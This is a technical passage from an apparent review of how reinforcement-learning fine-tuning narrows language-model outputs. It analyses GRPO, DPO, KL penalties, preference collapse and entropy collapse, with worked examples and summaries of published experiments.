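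Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every answer with less than the maximum reward disappears in the limit, and that among the best answers the more probable one keeps gaining. They leave open whether its probability approaches 1. For the softmax policy it does, which follows from a second conserved quantity. The gradients over all the logits sum to zero, so the product of the v values is constant. As C disappears, v_C grows without limit, so the product v_A v_B must shrink to zero. Since v_B always exceeds v_A by 1.33, only v_A can approach zero, and A's probability therefore approaches 1.

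A displaces B very slowly, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the remaining probability of a wrong one. If one unit of time is how long a logit takes to rise by one when its gradient is one, C falls to 1% after about 60 units. At that point A is 3.75 times as likely as B. A takes about 70,000 units to become a hundred times as likely as B. The theorem about the limit would therefore matter little for a training run that stops soon after the wrong answers are gone.

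The probability factor also holds back better answers that start out rare. Suppose an excellent answer has reward 1 and probability 0.1, a decent one has reward 0.9 and probability 0.8, and a worthless one has reward 0 and probability 0.1. The average reward is 0.82. The decent answer's logit rises at 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064 and the excellent one's at 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018, so at first the model shifts towards the decent answer. The excellent answer eventually wins, but if training stops early, the result looks just like premature convergence. Under the replicator equation, the excellent answer would gain on the decent one from the start.

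### Three algorithms, three kinds of decay

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the replicator equation to compare three training methods. It replaces the reward with a score φ meant to capture how each method credits a response, so the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities changes at the rate φ_i − φ_j. Its "diversity decay theorem" describes how the probabilities of correct responses then change.

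The first method, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), generates solutions, keeps those that reach the right answer and fine-tunes the model on them. In the theorem, a correct response's score depends on its share of the total probability the model assigns to correct responses. A has a share of 0.625 and B has 0.375, so their log-ratio initially grows at a rate of 0.25, the difference between their shares. That difference remains when C disappears and widens as A's share grows, until the model collapses onto A.

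This result depends heavily on the choice of score. If the model perfectly fitted the solutions it kept, it would produce A and B in the same 5 to 3 ratio in which it had sampled them, so filtering for correctness and imitating what remains does not in itself favour the more common solution.

For GRPO, the theorem gives all correct responses the same score. Their relative probabilities stay constant on average, but training on small batches constantly disturbs them and nothing restores them. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar describe this batch noise with the equations geneticists use for genetic drift, and conclude that the model eventually settles on one or a few correct responses.

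DPO has the opposite tendency. The score of a preferred response falls as its probability rises, so rarer preferred responses catch up until all are equally likely, though noise can still make them unequal. DPO also equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, which may not be what a user cares about. If nine preferred texts are rewordings of one method and a tenth uses another, equal probabilities give the first method 90% of the total.

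### Does GRPO drift, or does one answer win?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, get a different result for GRPO. They group a model's responses to a prompt into "reasoning modes", each a recurring way of solving the problem, and apply ordinary gradient ascent to the logits of the modes. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. With a perfect checker and large groups, the log-ratio of two correct modes then grows at

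(y_A − y_B) √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the total probability of wrong modes and the y values are shares of the correct probability. In the example this is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10, and the most common correct mode eventually takes everything. Wrong modes do the reverse and become more evenly spread as their total shrinks, because the most common mistake gets the strongest push downwards.

The two papers disagree because they assume different geometry. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar put GRPO's scores into the replicator equation, which implicitly assumes natural gradient steps. Rad and colleagues show that their model also becomes the replicator equation if every update includes a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. With the usual penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, the policy settles at a compromise instead. Neither version exactly describes an actual training run,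 since developers don't adjust a separate logit for each response or mode.

Normalization makes the winner-takes-all result more relevant in practice. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change the path the probabilities follow, but it speeds up the last part, where almost all answers are correct and the standard deviation is small. In the example, A becomes a hundred times as likely as B in fewer than 400 units of time instead of 70,000. Normalization also cancels the scale of the rewards, so with only two reward levels, a tiny gap has the same effect as a large one. In this respect GRPO resembles tournament selection, which depends only on rank.

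Under ordinary gradient ascent, the choice of what to count as one response can also change which method wins. Rad and colleagues say that their conclusions hold for any reasonable grouping into modes, and grouping is indeed harmless under the replicator equation, because equally rewarded responses all grow at the same relative rate. For an example under gradient ascent, suppose method A's probability of 0.5 is spread over 50 wordings at 0.01 each, while method B always appears in a single wording at 0.3. If every wording has its own logit, B's rises at 0.06 and each of A's at only 0.002, so B wins even though A was more common at first. Predicting which approach will survive therefore requires an assumption, which the theory doesn't supply, about how the network represents approaches.

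An experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues hints at which geometry is closer to practice. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to behave as a mixture of three characters who answer questions labelled with years up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refuse later ones. The characters made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the training data. They then ran GRPO on questions labelled 2025, where the second and third characters do equally well. If those two had kept their 3:1 ratio, the second could have reached at most 75%, but it reached 81%. The excess is weak evidence that GRPO amplifies the leader, because the mixture the model learned may have differed a little from the data, and always choosing the most likely token during evaluation can exaggerate a lead.

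Rad and colleagues also consider checkers that make mistakes. Let J be the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer minus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Wrong modes still disappear if J is positive, only more slowly, but they take over if J is negative. When Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J. The experiment supports the theory's account of noise, but because the results concern accuracy, they do not test its prediction about competing correct methods.

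### How much drift to expect

Because each group of samples is finite, chance also affects all of these dynamics. Both papers describe this effect with the Wright–Fisher model, in which each generation is made by copying randomly chosen parents. This is the same random copying that halves variety in a population of ten in about seven generations.

A training update changes a policy much less than a new generation changes a population. Suppose ten sampled answers move the policy a tenth of the way from its current probabilities towards the proportions in the sample. Each update then multiplies the chance that two answers differ by 1 − 0.1²/10, or 0.999, so that chance takes about 690 updates on the same prompt to halve. Rad and colleagues went through their training problems only twice. At that rate, drift on separate prompts could hardly remove a common method, though the effects could add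 up if many prompts moved the model in the same direction.

Drift in GRPO also stops once the model solves a prompt. If every answer in a group is correct, every reward equals the group average, so all the advantages are zero and the update does nothing. Genetic drift, by contrast, continues among equally fit variants until one is left. The noise term that Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use behaves like genetic drift, so it probably overstates how often GRPO settles on one correct answer by chance.

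### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute collapse to the objective itself. Expected return sums each outcome's probability times its reward, so each outcome's learning signal includes its current probability, and common outcomes become more common. They derive the same log-ratio equation as for ordinary gradient ascent and conclude that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy or optimization algorithm.

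The conclusion is too strong, because natural gradient ascent maximizes the same expected return and keeps the ratio of A to B at 5 to 3 forever. Sinha and colleagues also describe a point of no return, after which the outcome with the strongest signal must end up with all the probability. But in the earlier example, the decent answer has the strongest signal at the start and still loses in the end, as Barzdukas and colleagues proved it must.

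Their remedy does not depend on those claims. Inverse probability scaling divides each outcome's reward by its current probability and treats that probability as a constant when computing the gradient. The logits then change at

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i Σ r_k,

which is zero when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the example, A's logit at first stays where it is, B's rises at 0.4 and C's falls at 0.4. The model ends with A and B at a half each.

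In practice, Sinha and colleagues estimate an outcome's probability from how often it appears in a GRPO group, so they divide its reward by its number of copies, up to a constant. This is equivalent to fitness sharing, an older method from evolutionary computation, with a sharing radius so small that only identical outcomes share the reward. Fitness sharing also has the same equilibrium, in which each outcome's share is proportional to its reward.

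The table applies each rule to the example with A at 0.5, B at 0.3 and C at 0.2.

| Rule | Initial change in log(p_A/p_B) | Final shares of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | 0 | 0.625 and 0.375 |
| Ordinary gradient | +0.04 | 1 and 0 |
| Ordinary gradient, GRPO normalization | +0.10 | 1 and 0 |
| STaR, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model it | +0.25 | 1 and 0 |
| DPO, as Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar model it | Negative | 0.5 and 0.5 |
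| Inverse probability scaling | −0.40 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Sinha and colleagues tested the remedy, inverse probability scaling, on a grid with several equally good regions, where they knew the reward-proportional distribution exactly. In two dimensions, with four such regions, standard GRPO put most of its probability on one of them despite an entropy bonus, and so did FlowRL, a method meant to match probabilities to rewards. Inverse probability scaling covered all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with 16 regions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

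Small groups may limit the method. Before normalization, the total credit an outcome receives from a group is its reward if it appears and zero otherwise. In groups of eight, an outcome with probability 0.3 appears 94% of the time, so on average it gets almost full credit. An outcome with probability 0.01 appears in only 8% of groups, so its average credit is still roughly proportional to its probability. With groups this small, the correction protects fairly common alternatives but does little for rare ones.

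Assigning probability in proportion to reward also works only if bad outcomes get no reward. If two correct answers get a reward of 1 each and a thousand wrong answers get 0.1 each, the wrong answers have 98% of the probability at equilibrium.

An entropy bonus has a similar weakness. If its weight is ε, each wrong text ends up e^(−1/ε) times as likely as a correct one. At ε = 0.1 that ratio is about 1/22,000, so a million wrong texts would together be about 45 times as likely as one correct text.

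Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar therefore add a term that lowers a correct response's score according to the total probability of similar correct responses, as fitness sharing does by dividing the score. They prove that with this term and some entropy, their idealized training settles on a single stable distribution in which every response keeps some probability. As in fitness sharing, the measure of similarity determines whether that distribution preserves different methods or just different phrasings.

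### One set of weights instead of a population

A model uses the same weights to respond to every prompt, so an update on one prompt also changes its responses to others. All of these equations leave out this effect because they treat each prompt's responses as having their own independent logits.

To build an extreme case, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to answer as either of two characters, with about equal probability. Alice answered science questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. The same questions appeared under both labels. GRPO on questions labelled A made the model answer as Alice almost every time. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. Training on label B produced the opposite result.

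The effect also occurred without names, in a version where the model learned to reason in English when it was going to answer questions labelled A and refuse the others, and in Chinese when it was going to refuse the A questions and answer the others. The reward depended only on the final answers to questions labelled B, but training still raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40% to 95%, and accuracy on them fell from 55% to 11%.

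Geneticists call this hitchhiking, where a trait spreads because it is inherited with a useful one. A model could lose a style or viewpoint in the same way, even if no one ever rewarded or penalized it. But the researchers created these links on purpose, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training data contains strong ones. Shared weights can also help a rare method, since rewards for using it on one prompt may make it more likely on another.

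A population also has differences between individuals, which a single distribution lacks. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses agents that each learn their own strategy for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and keep a partner only if both cooperated. With two rounds per episode, cooperation grows only if b times the variance between agents exceeds 2c, where b is the benefit of a partner's cooperation and c is the cost of cooperating. A population divided between frequent cooperators and frequent defectors can meet this condition, while identical agents who each cooperate half the time never can, even if the overall rate of cooperation is the same.

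For this reason, the theorems about crowding and island models don't carry over to a single policy, which has no separate candidates or groups to keep apart. A developer could imitate islands by training several copies of a model separately, but the variety would then be spread across the copies. Results about crossover don't carry over either, because GRPO has no step that combines parts of two successful responses.

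The results about selection itself depend less on having separate individuals. Worse responses lose probability to better ones, and dividing rewards among similar responses can keep several alternatives in balance. Both results follow from the equations for how each response's share of probability changes, although they may hold less exactly when responses share weights.

Selection also can't favour a variant that never appears. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, a mode with zero probability stays at zero. A softmax never assigns exactly zero probability, but an answer that a language model gives once in a million attempts will almost never appear in a group of eight and be rewarded.

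But extinction need not be permanent. A developer who keeps the base model can sample from it again or restart training from it with a different reward. Evolutionary algorithms need an archive to recover lost variants, and the saved base model already serves as one. This helps only people who have access to the base model, which users of the finished assistant usually do not.

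## How the reward objective turns a small preference into near-certainty

When two answers earn the same reward and there is no KL penalty, every mixture of them is optimal, and the learning dynamics determine which one the model learns. With a KL penalty towards a fixed reference model, each prompt has a single optimal distribution, whatever path training takes. That distribution can give almost no probability to a view held by a large minority, even if the reward model measures people's preferences without error.

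### The best policy under a KL penalty

For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Consider the distribution

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all responses. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If this replaces the reward in the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

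A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*. Z also cancels when one response's probability is divided by another's:

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β).

Training thus starts from the reference model's odds and multiplies them by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap.

### What happens to a 55% majority

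Suppose 55% of people prefer response A to response B. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring A equal the difference in reward, so the fitted reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If the reference model gives the two responses equally often, the optimal odds of A over B are (0.55/0.45)^(1/β). With β = 1, the trained model gives A 55% of the time, the same rate at which people prefer it. With β = 0.05, the exponent is 20 and the model gives A 98% of the time.

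The table shows A's optimal share for three reference models.

| β | A starts at 50% | A starts at 20% | A starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 23% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 27% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 65% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 93% | 36% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

A large β keeps the probabilities close to the reference model's, and a small one puts nearly all the probability on the answer the majority prefers. For A's share to end at exactly 55%, β would have to be 1 if that share starts at 50%, about 0.13 if it starts at 20% and about 0.04 if it starts at 1%, but a training run normally uses one β for all its prompts. If the reference model already gives A more than 55%, no β produces 55%, because training can only raise A's share.

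These figures assume that people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, that the reward model has learned them exactly, that the network can represent any distribution, and that training reaches the optimum. Real runs stop before that point, so a model trained with a small β may end up less extreme than the table predicts. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a developer's β means little without the reward scale.

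### What a single reward model averages

A gap of 0.20 could come from a population in which everyone slightly prefers A, or from one in which 55% strongly prefer A and 45% strongly prefer B. Annotators who slightly prefer familiar wording can also create a gap.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. In the paper's example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its mostly high-income customers. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less.

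Suppose that 80% of users each lose one unit of benefit when the assistant mentions the grant, and the other 20% each gain ten. Mentioning it benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but users prefer leaving it out in four out of five comparisons, so the reward gap is ln 4. If the model starts out equally likely to mention the grant or omit it, and β = 0.05, the odds against mentioning it after training are 4^20, or about a trillion to one.

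With more than two responses, the majority's favorite may not receive the highest reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response wins a comparison with another one. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 55% of the time. B loses to A but always beats C, so its average is 72.5%, and the reward model scores it above A. The 55% could make A score highest by pretending to prefer C to B, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one number, which makes disagreement visible.

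Researchers disagree about whether RLHF serves a divided population well even on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) showed that average user benefit can fall short of the best achievable by a factor that grows exponentially with a parameter of the Bradley–Terry model. A reply, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference model tends to give, and argues that the loss isn't inherent to RLHF. Neither result settles whether RLHF serves minorities well, because the average can be high even when the model serves one group badly.

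### Preference collapse and preference matching

In the table, a response that starts at 1% stays near 1% when β = 1, although most people prefer it. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. If the reference model almost never gives one of two responses, the trained model won't either, so training disregards the preferences of people who want that response. This happens even with a perfect reward model, so collecting better preference data would not fix it.

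When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two small models, the reference model usually gave one of the pair almost all of their combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of about a half, ten extra tokens make a text about a thousand times less likely. A large gap in probability between two texts may therefore come from their length rather than the opinions they express, so this result is weak evidence about minority views.

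Preference matching replaces the KL penalty with a term R(π), chosen so that the optimum matches people's preferences by giving each response a probability proportional to e^r. At the optimum of Σ π(r + R(π)), the quantity r + d(πR)/dπ must be the same for every response. Matching requires r to equal log π plus a constant, so d(πR)/dπ must equal −log π plus a constant. Integrating gives R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The average of −log π is the entropy, so the new term is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly one. In the 55% example, this gives 55% from any starting point because the reference model no longer appears in the formula.

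But without the reference model to keep the text readable, the entropy bonus also favours nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They therefore applied the entropy term only to responses to which the reference model assigns a high enough probability, and kept the KL penalty for the rest. This makes the text readable again, but it does not help preserve views that the reference model hardly ever expresses.

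Xiao and colleagues tested this version by comparing each trained model's preferences between pairs of responses with the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. Despite the closer match, the Llama model's measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so its output was no more varied by that measure, and its responses more than doubled in length. The test also compares texts, whereas matching public opinion would mean grouping them by the stance they take.

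### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

The penalty used so far, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is called reverse KL and averages over the trained model's responses. Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses. It heavily penalizes the trained model for dropping responses the reference model would give, so researchers often expect it to preserve variety.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings specify a concentrated target in either direction. With reverse KL and β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one of two equally likely responses more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. With forward KL, the optimum is

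β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. This also concentrates on the best response as β shrinks.

This formula also concentrates probability on the preferred response, but far more slowly than reverse KL. In the 55% example with an even start, it leaves the minority response at 11% when β = 0.05, compared with 2% under reverse KL. At β = 0.001, people would still encounter the minority response about once in 400 answers, compared with once in 10^87 under reverse KL. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) also treats this choice as important. Its method repeatedly refers back to samples from the initial model, and the paper reports that the method improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and database queries.

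GX-Chen and colleagues' other main result is that when correct answers earn equal rewards, as they usually do in RLVR, the optimal ratio between their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. This holds under either penalty and for any value of β. Training therefore never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. But calling this a design for collapse seems too strong, because the target is concentrated only if the reference model already was. If the reference model produces two correct methods in a ratio of 5 to 3, the optimum keeps that ratio.

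One of their experiments suggests that the optimum is only part of the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across several values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number. Most settled on 1, which the base model favoured. But the optimal ratio of 1s to 2s was the same in every run, so any run that settled on 2 missed the optimum. Learning dynamics or chance must have contributed to those results.

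### Changing the rewards to change the target

If the formula for the optimum is known, a developer can work backwards from the distribution they want. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, does this for all responses whose reward reaches a threshold. It picks as its anchor z the good response that the reference model finds most likely. Every good response y then receives the reward

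r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

At the optimum, the bonus for rarer responses exactly cancels their lower reference probability, so all good responses are equally likely. Responses below the threshold keep their original rewards. The adjustment can be tiny. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and β is 0.05, the rarer one needs a reward of 1.026 instead of 1.

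In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs produced the two numbers almost equally often while still learning the required format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts and tested it on creative questions. The number of distinct kinds of answer averaged 4.01 for the base model, 3.96 after GRPO and 4.62 after MARA with forward KL. The standard errors were about 0.25, so MARA's gain is only suggestive. MARA also scored higher than GRPO on a reward model not used in training, but diversity measured by embeddings fell from 0.220 to 0.193 under both methods. In a drug-discovery test, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard algorithm, with roughly the same range of chemical structures.

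Equal shares are a sensible target for a question with several correct answers, but the right target is harder to choose for opinions. If both responses in the 55% example pass the threshold, MARA gives each 50%, and it would do the same if the split were 99 to 1. It does nothing to preserve a view that scores just below the threshold. By choosing the threshold, the developer would therefore decide which views count as acceptable.

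Inverse probability scaling has a different difficulty with preference data. Sinha and colleagues show that adding a KL penalty to their method produces a compromise between the reference model and shares proportional to reward. These shares depend on the absolute size of the rewards, but the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between them. Rewards of 0.2 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 10.2 and 10, but proportional shares would be 100% and 0% for the first pair and close to even for the second.

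### Why a nonzero probability guarantees little

The same formula can seem to prove the opposite. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train a model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps that fool an error detector. They conclude that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because the model can't rule out all responses but one. An exponential is always positive, they argue, so any response with a positive probability under the reference model also has a positive probability at the optimum.

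The theorem is correct, but its definition of collapse is too narrow to help users. At β = 0.01, the minority response in the 55% example has a probability of about one in 500 million. Even at β = 0.05, someone who asks ten times has an 84% chance of never seeing it. A softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the guarantee holds for varied and collapsed models alike. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens when they generate text, which can turn a small probability into zero. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses as the penalty weakens.

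The formula applies to each prompt separately, which is a better reason for optimism. "What should the government spend on schools?" and "Make the case for spending less on schools" have different reference probabilities and different rewards. If annotators reward faithful answers to the second prompt, the optimal policy favours those answers, however concentrated its answers to the first become. The optimal policy can therefore be narrow by default and still fully steerable, although the formula ignores how training on one prompt affects answers to others through shared weights.

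### Noise that accumulates over a long run

In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) attribute diversity loss to the way real training departs from an ideal update. When rewards are 0 or 1, the ideal update keeps correct answers in the same proportions to one another, as the replicator equation does. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this never helps rare answers, but Huang and colleagues think the proportions are worth preserving. Real training doesn't preserve them because each update relies on a limited sample.

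Their clearest case is a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with no selection at all. The updates average out to zero, but entropy still tends to fall, through the same process as genetic drift. Suppose two answers start at 50% each, and a noisy update moves the split to 60:40 or 40:60 with equal chance. The average share is still 50%, but the entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 either way. From 60:40, another step of the same size could restore the even split, raising entropy, or lead to 70:30, lowering it by more, so the average entropy falls again, to 0.652.

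The theorem requires entropy to be concave along each possible update, meaning that its graph curves downwards. In a softmax policy with two answers, that holds only while the more common answer has a probability below about 82%. Beyond that point, symmetric noise in the logits raises entropy on average. The theorem therefore explains the start of a decline in entropy better than a complete collapse.

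An experiment by Huang and colleagues helps separate the effect of noise from the tendency of common answers to reinforce themselves. They gave every sampled answer a reward of −1, which punished common answers the most. Entropy still declined over time, through rare, sharp drops, even though this punishment might be expected to spread the probabilities out. In ordinary reinforcement learning, methods that reduce noise by subtracting a baseline from the reward, as GRPO does, slowed the loss of entropy while reaching a similar reward.

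Huang and colleagues' remedy, conditional KL, penalizes changes in the mix of correct answers but not the shift of probability from wrong answers to correct ones. It measures how much more likely each correct answer in a group has become than under the reference model, and penalizes only deviations from the average across the group's correct answers. They tested it by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems for up to 20 epochs. Conditional KL gave higher accuracy than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety among correct answers. Models trained with no penalty did well on problems similar to the training set, but their pass@k collapsed on a much harder competition set.

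## Training experiments on entropy and exploration

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn only from the answers it samples. If it almost always samples the same answer, it is unlikely to find a better one. Researchers usually monitor this loss of exploration through token entropy, averaged over many responses, and call a rapid fall towards zero "entropy collapse". Entropy also falls when a model stops making mistakes, so a fall does not always indicate a problem.

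### The entropy–accuracy law

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and coding problems, without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. The last 1,600 steps accounted for less than 7% of the gain in accuracy.

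Accuracy on validation problems, R, and entropy, H, closely followed the curve

R = −a·e^H + b.

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and its training data, but they were the same under three training algorithms. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models, then used it to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps, with an average error of about one percentage point. The formula calculates accuracy from a given entropy, so it can't be used to predict how fast entropy will fall.

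At zero entropy, e^H equals 1, so the maximum accuracy under the formula is b − a. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model gains accuracy by losing entropy and stops improving when no entropy is left.

A good fit can't establish that conclusion, because entropy and accuracy both changed quickly and then levelled off, and a curve with two adjustable coefficients could fit two such quantities even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues also acknowledge that other researchers saw different patterns when they used other models or trained on answers the model had not generated.

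### Which updates lower entropy

Their explanation of how entropy falls has a stronger basis, because it follows from the definition of entropy. Suppose an update changes each logit z_i by a small amount Δz_i. The probability p_i then changes by p_i(Δz_i − m), where m = Σ p_j Δz_j is the average change. Entropy, −Σ p log p, changes by

−Σ p_i (Δz_i − m) log p_i = −Cov(log p, Δz).

When training mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The covariance is negative and entropy rises if training mostly raises the logits of unlikely tokens instead.

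Under natural gradient ascent, each answer's logit changes in proportion to the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. In the earlier example, a model gives correct answers A and B with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3 and a wrong answer C with probability 0.2. The advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8, and the covariance is 0.116. C accounts for 80% of the covariance, so most of the initial fall in entropy comes from suppressing a rare mistake. If C were the only correct answer, every advantage would change sign, and entropy would at first rise at the same rate.

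When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout and tracked how fast entropy fell. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where likely answers tend to be right. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, later checked the formula on 44 intervals between saved versions of their models. It correctly predicted whether entropy rose or fell in 42 of them.

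A few tokens dominate the process. Cui and colleagues subtract the batch average from each sampled token's log-probability and from its advantage, then multiply the two differences to get the token's score. At the first training step, the mean score was 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 among the top 0.02%.

They propose two remedies that act only on high-scoring tokens. Clip-Cov randomly picks some of these tokens, about 2 in every 10,000 tokens in the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov adds a KL penalty on the highest-scoring tokens, which reduces how much the update changes their probabilities. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

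| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

When entropy under plain GRPO levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was more than ten times higher. Other ways of keeping entropy up did not help. An entropy bonus did little at a small weight, stabilized entropy at 0.005 without beating the other methods, and made entropy explode at 0.01. A KL penalty towards the reference model also stabilized entropy, but it lowered accuracy.

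Cui and colleagues report no relationship between the entropy their interventions produced and the model's performance. The gains from Clip-Cov and KL-Cov may therefore depend on which updates they block rather than on how much entropy they preserve.

### How the two clipping limits affect entropy

The table's second method changes a part of GRPO that itself affects entropy. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of samples. To keep the model from moving too far, it tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model generated the batch. A token in a better-than-average answer stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above 1 + ε_high, and a token in a worse-than-average answer stops contributing once it falls below 1 − ε_low. A common choice is 0.2 for both ε_high and ε_low.

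The limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently, although they look symmetrical. A token with a probability of 0.9 cannot reach the upper limit, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches it at 0.012. The upper limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens that led to good answers, which lowers entropy.

The lower limit mostly protects rare tokens. The token with probability 0.01 reaches it when its log-odds fall by 0.23, while the token with probability 0.9 reaches it when its log-odds fall by 1.25. Keeping rare tokens from becoming even rarer raises entropy.

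Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, prove both effects for a simplified model, assuming that one token has most of the probability. This is realistic for language models. In the 3-billion-parameter model they examined, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

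They then trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models with random rewards, which give no information about which answers are better. With both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect and entropy still fell in all three model families. The algorithm itself therefore causes some of the entropy collapse.

A more controlled test with real rewards used copies of a model taken after its first update and changed only the clipping in the second update. Clipping at the upper limit lowered entropy and clipping at the lower limit raised it, whether or not the other limit was active.

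They also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with each limit removed in turn. The figures are averages over four benchmarks and three runs.

| Clipping limits | Accuracy of a single answer | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.2 | 38.0% | 53.5% |
| No upper limit | 38.2% | 58.5% |
| No lower limit | 35.6% | 50.2% |

Removing the upper limit hardly changed single-answer accuracy, but it made the model more likely to find a correct answer in 32 attempts (pass@32). The standard deviations for pass@32 were 2.6 to 4.7 points, so this improvement is fairly convincing, while the drop from removing the lower limit is less convincing. In a second experiment, with 15 combinations of limits, higher entropy was again associated with higher pass@32 but not clearly with higher single-answer accuracy.

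In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), taking more gradient steps per batch made entropy collapse faster and generally worsened test performance. Clipping may also help explain this result, because it can only take effect after the first step on each batch, once the probabilities have changed. The report attributes the drop in performance to training with samples from an outdated version of the model.

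### Base models overtake trained ones at large k

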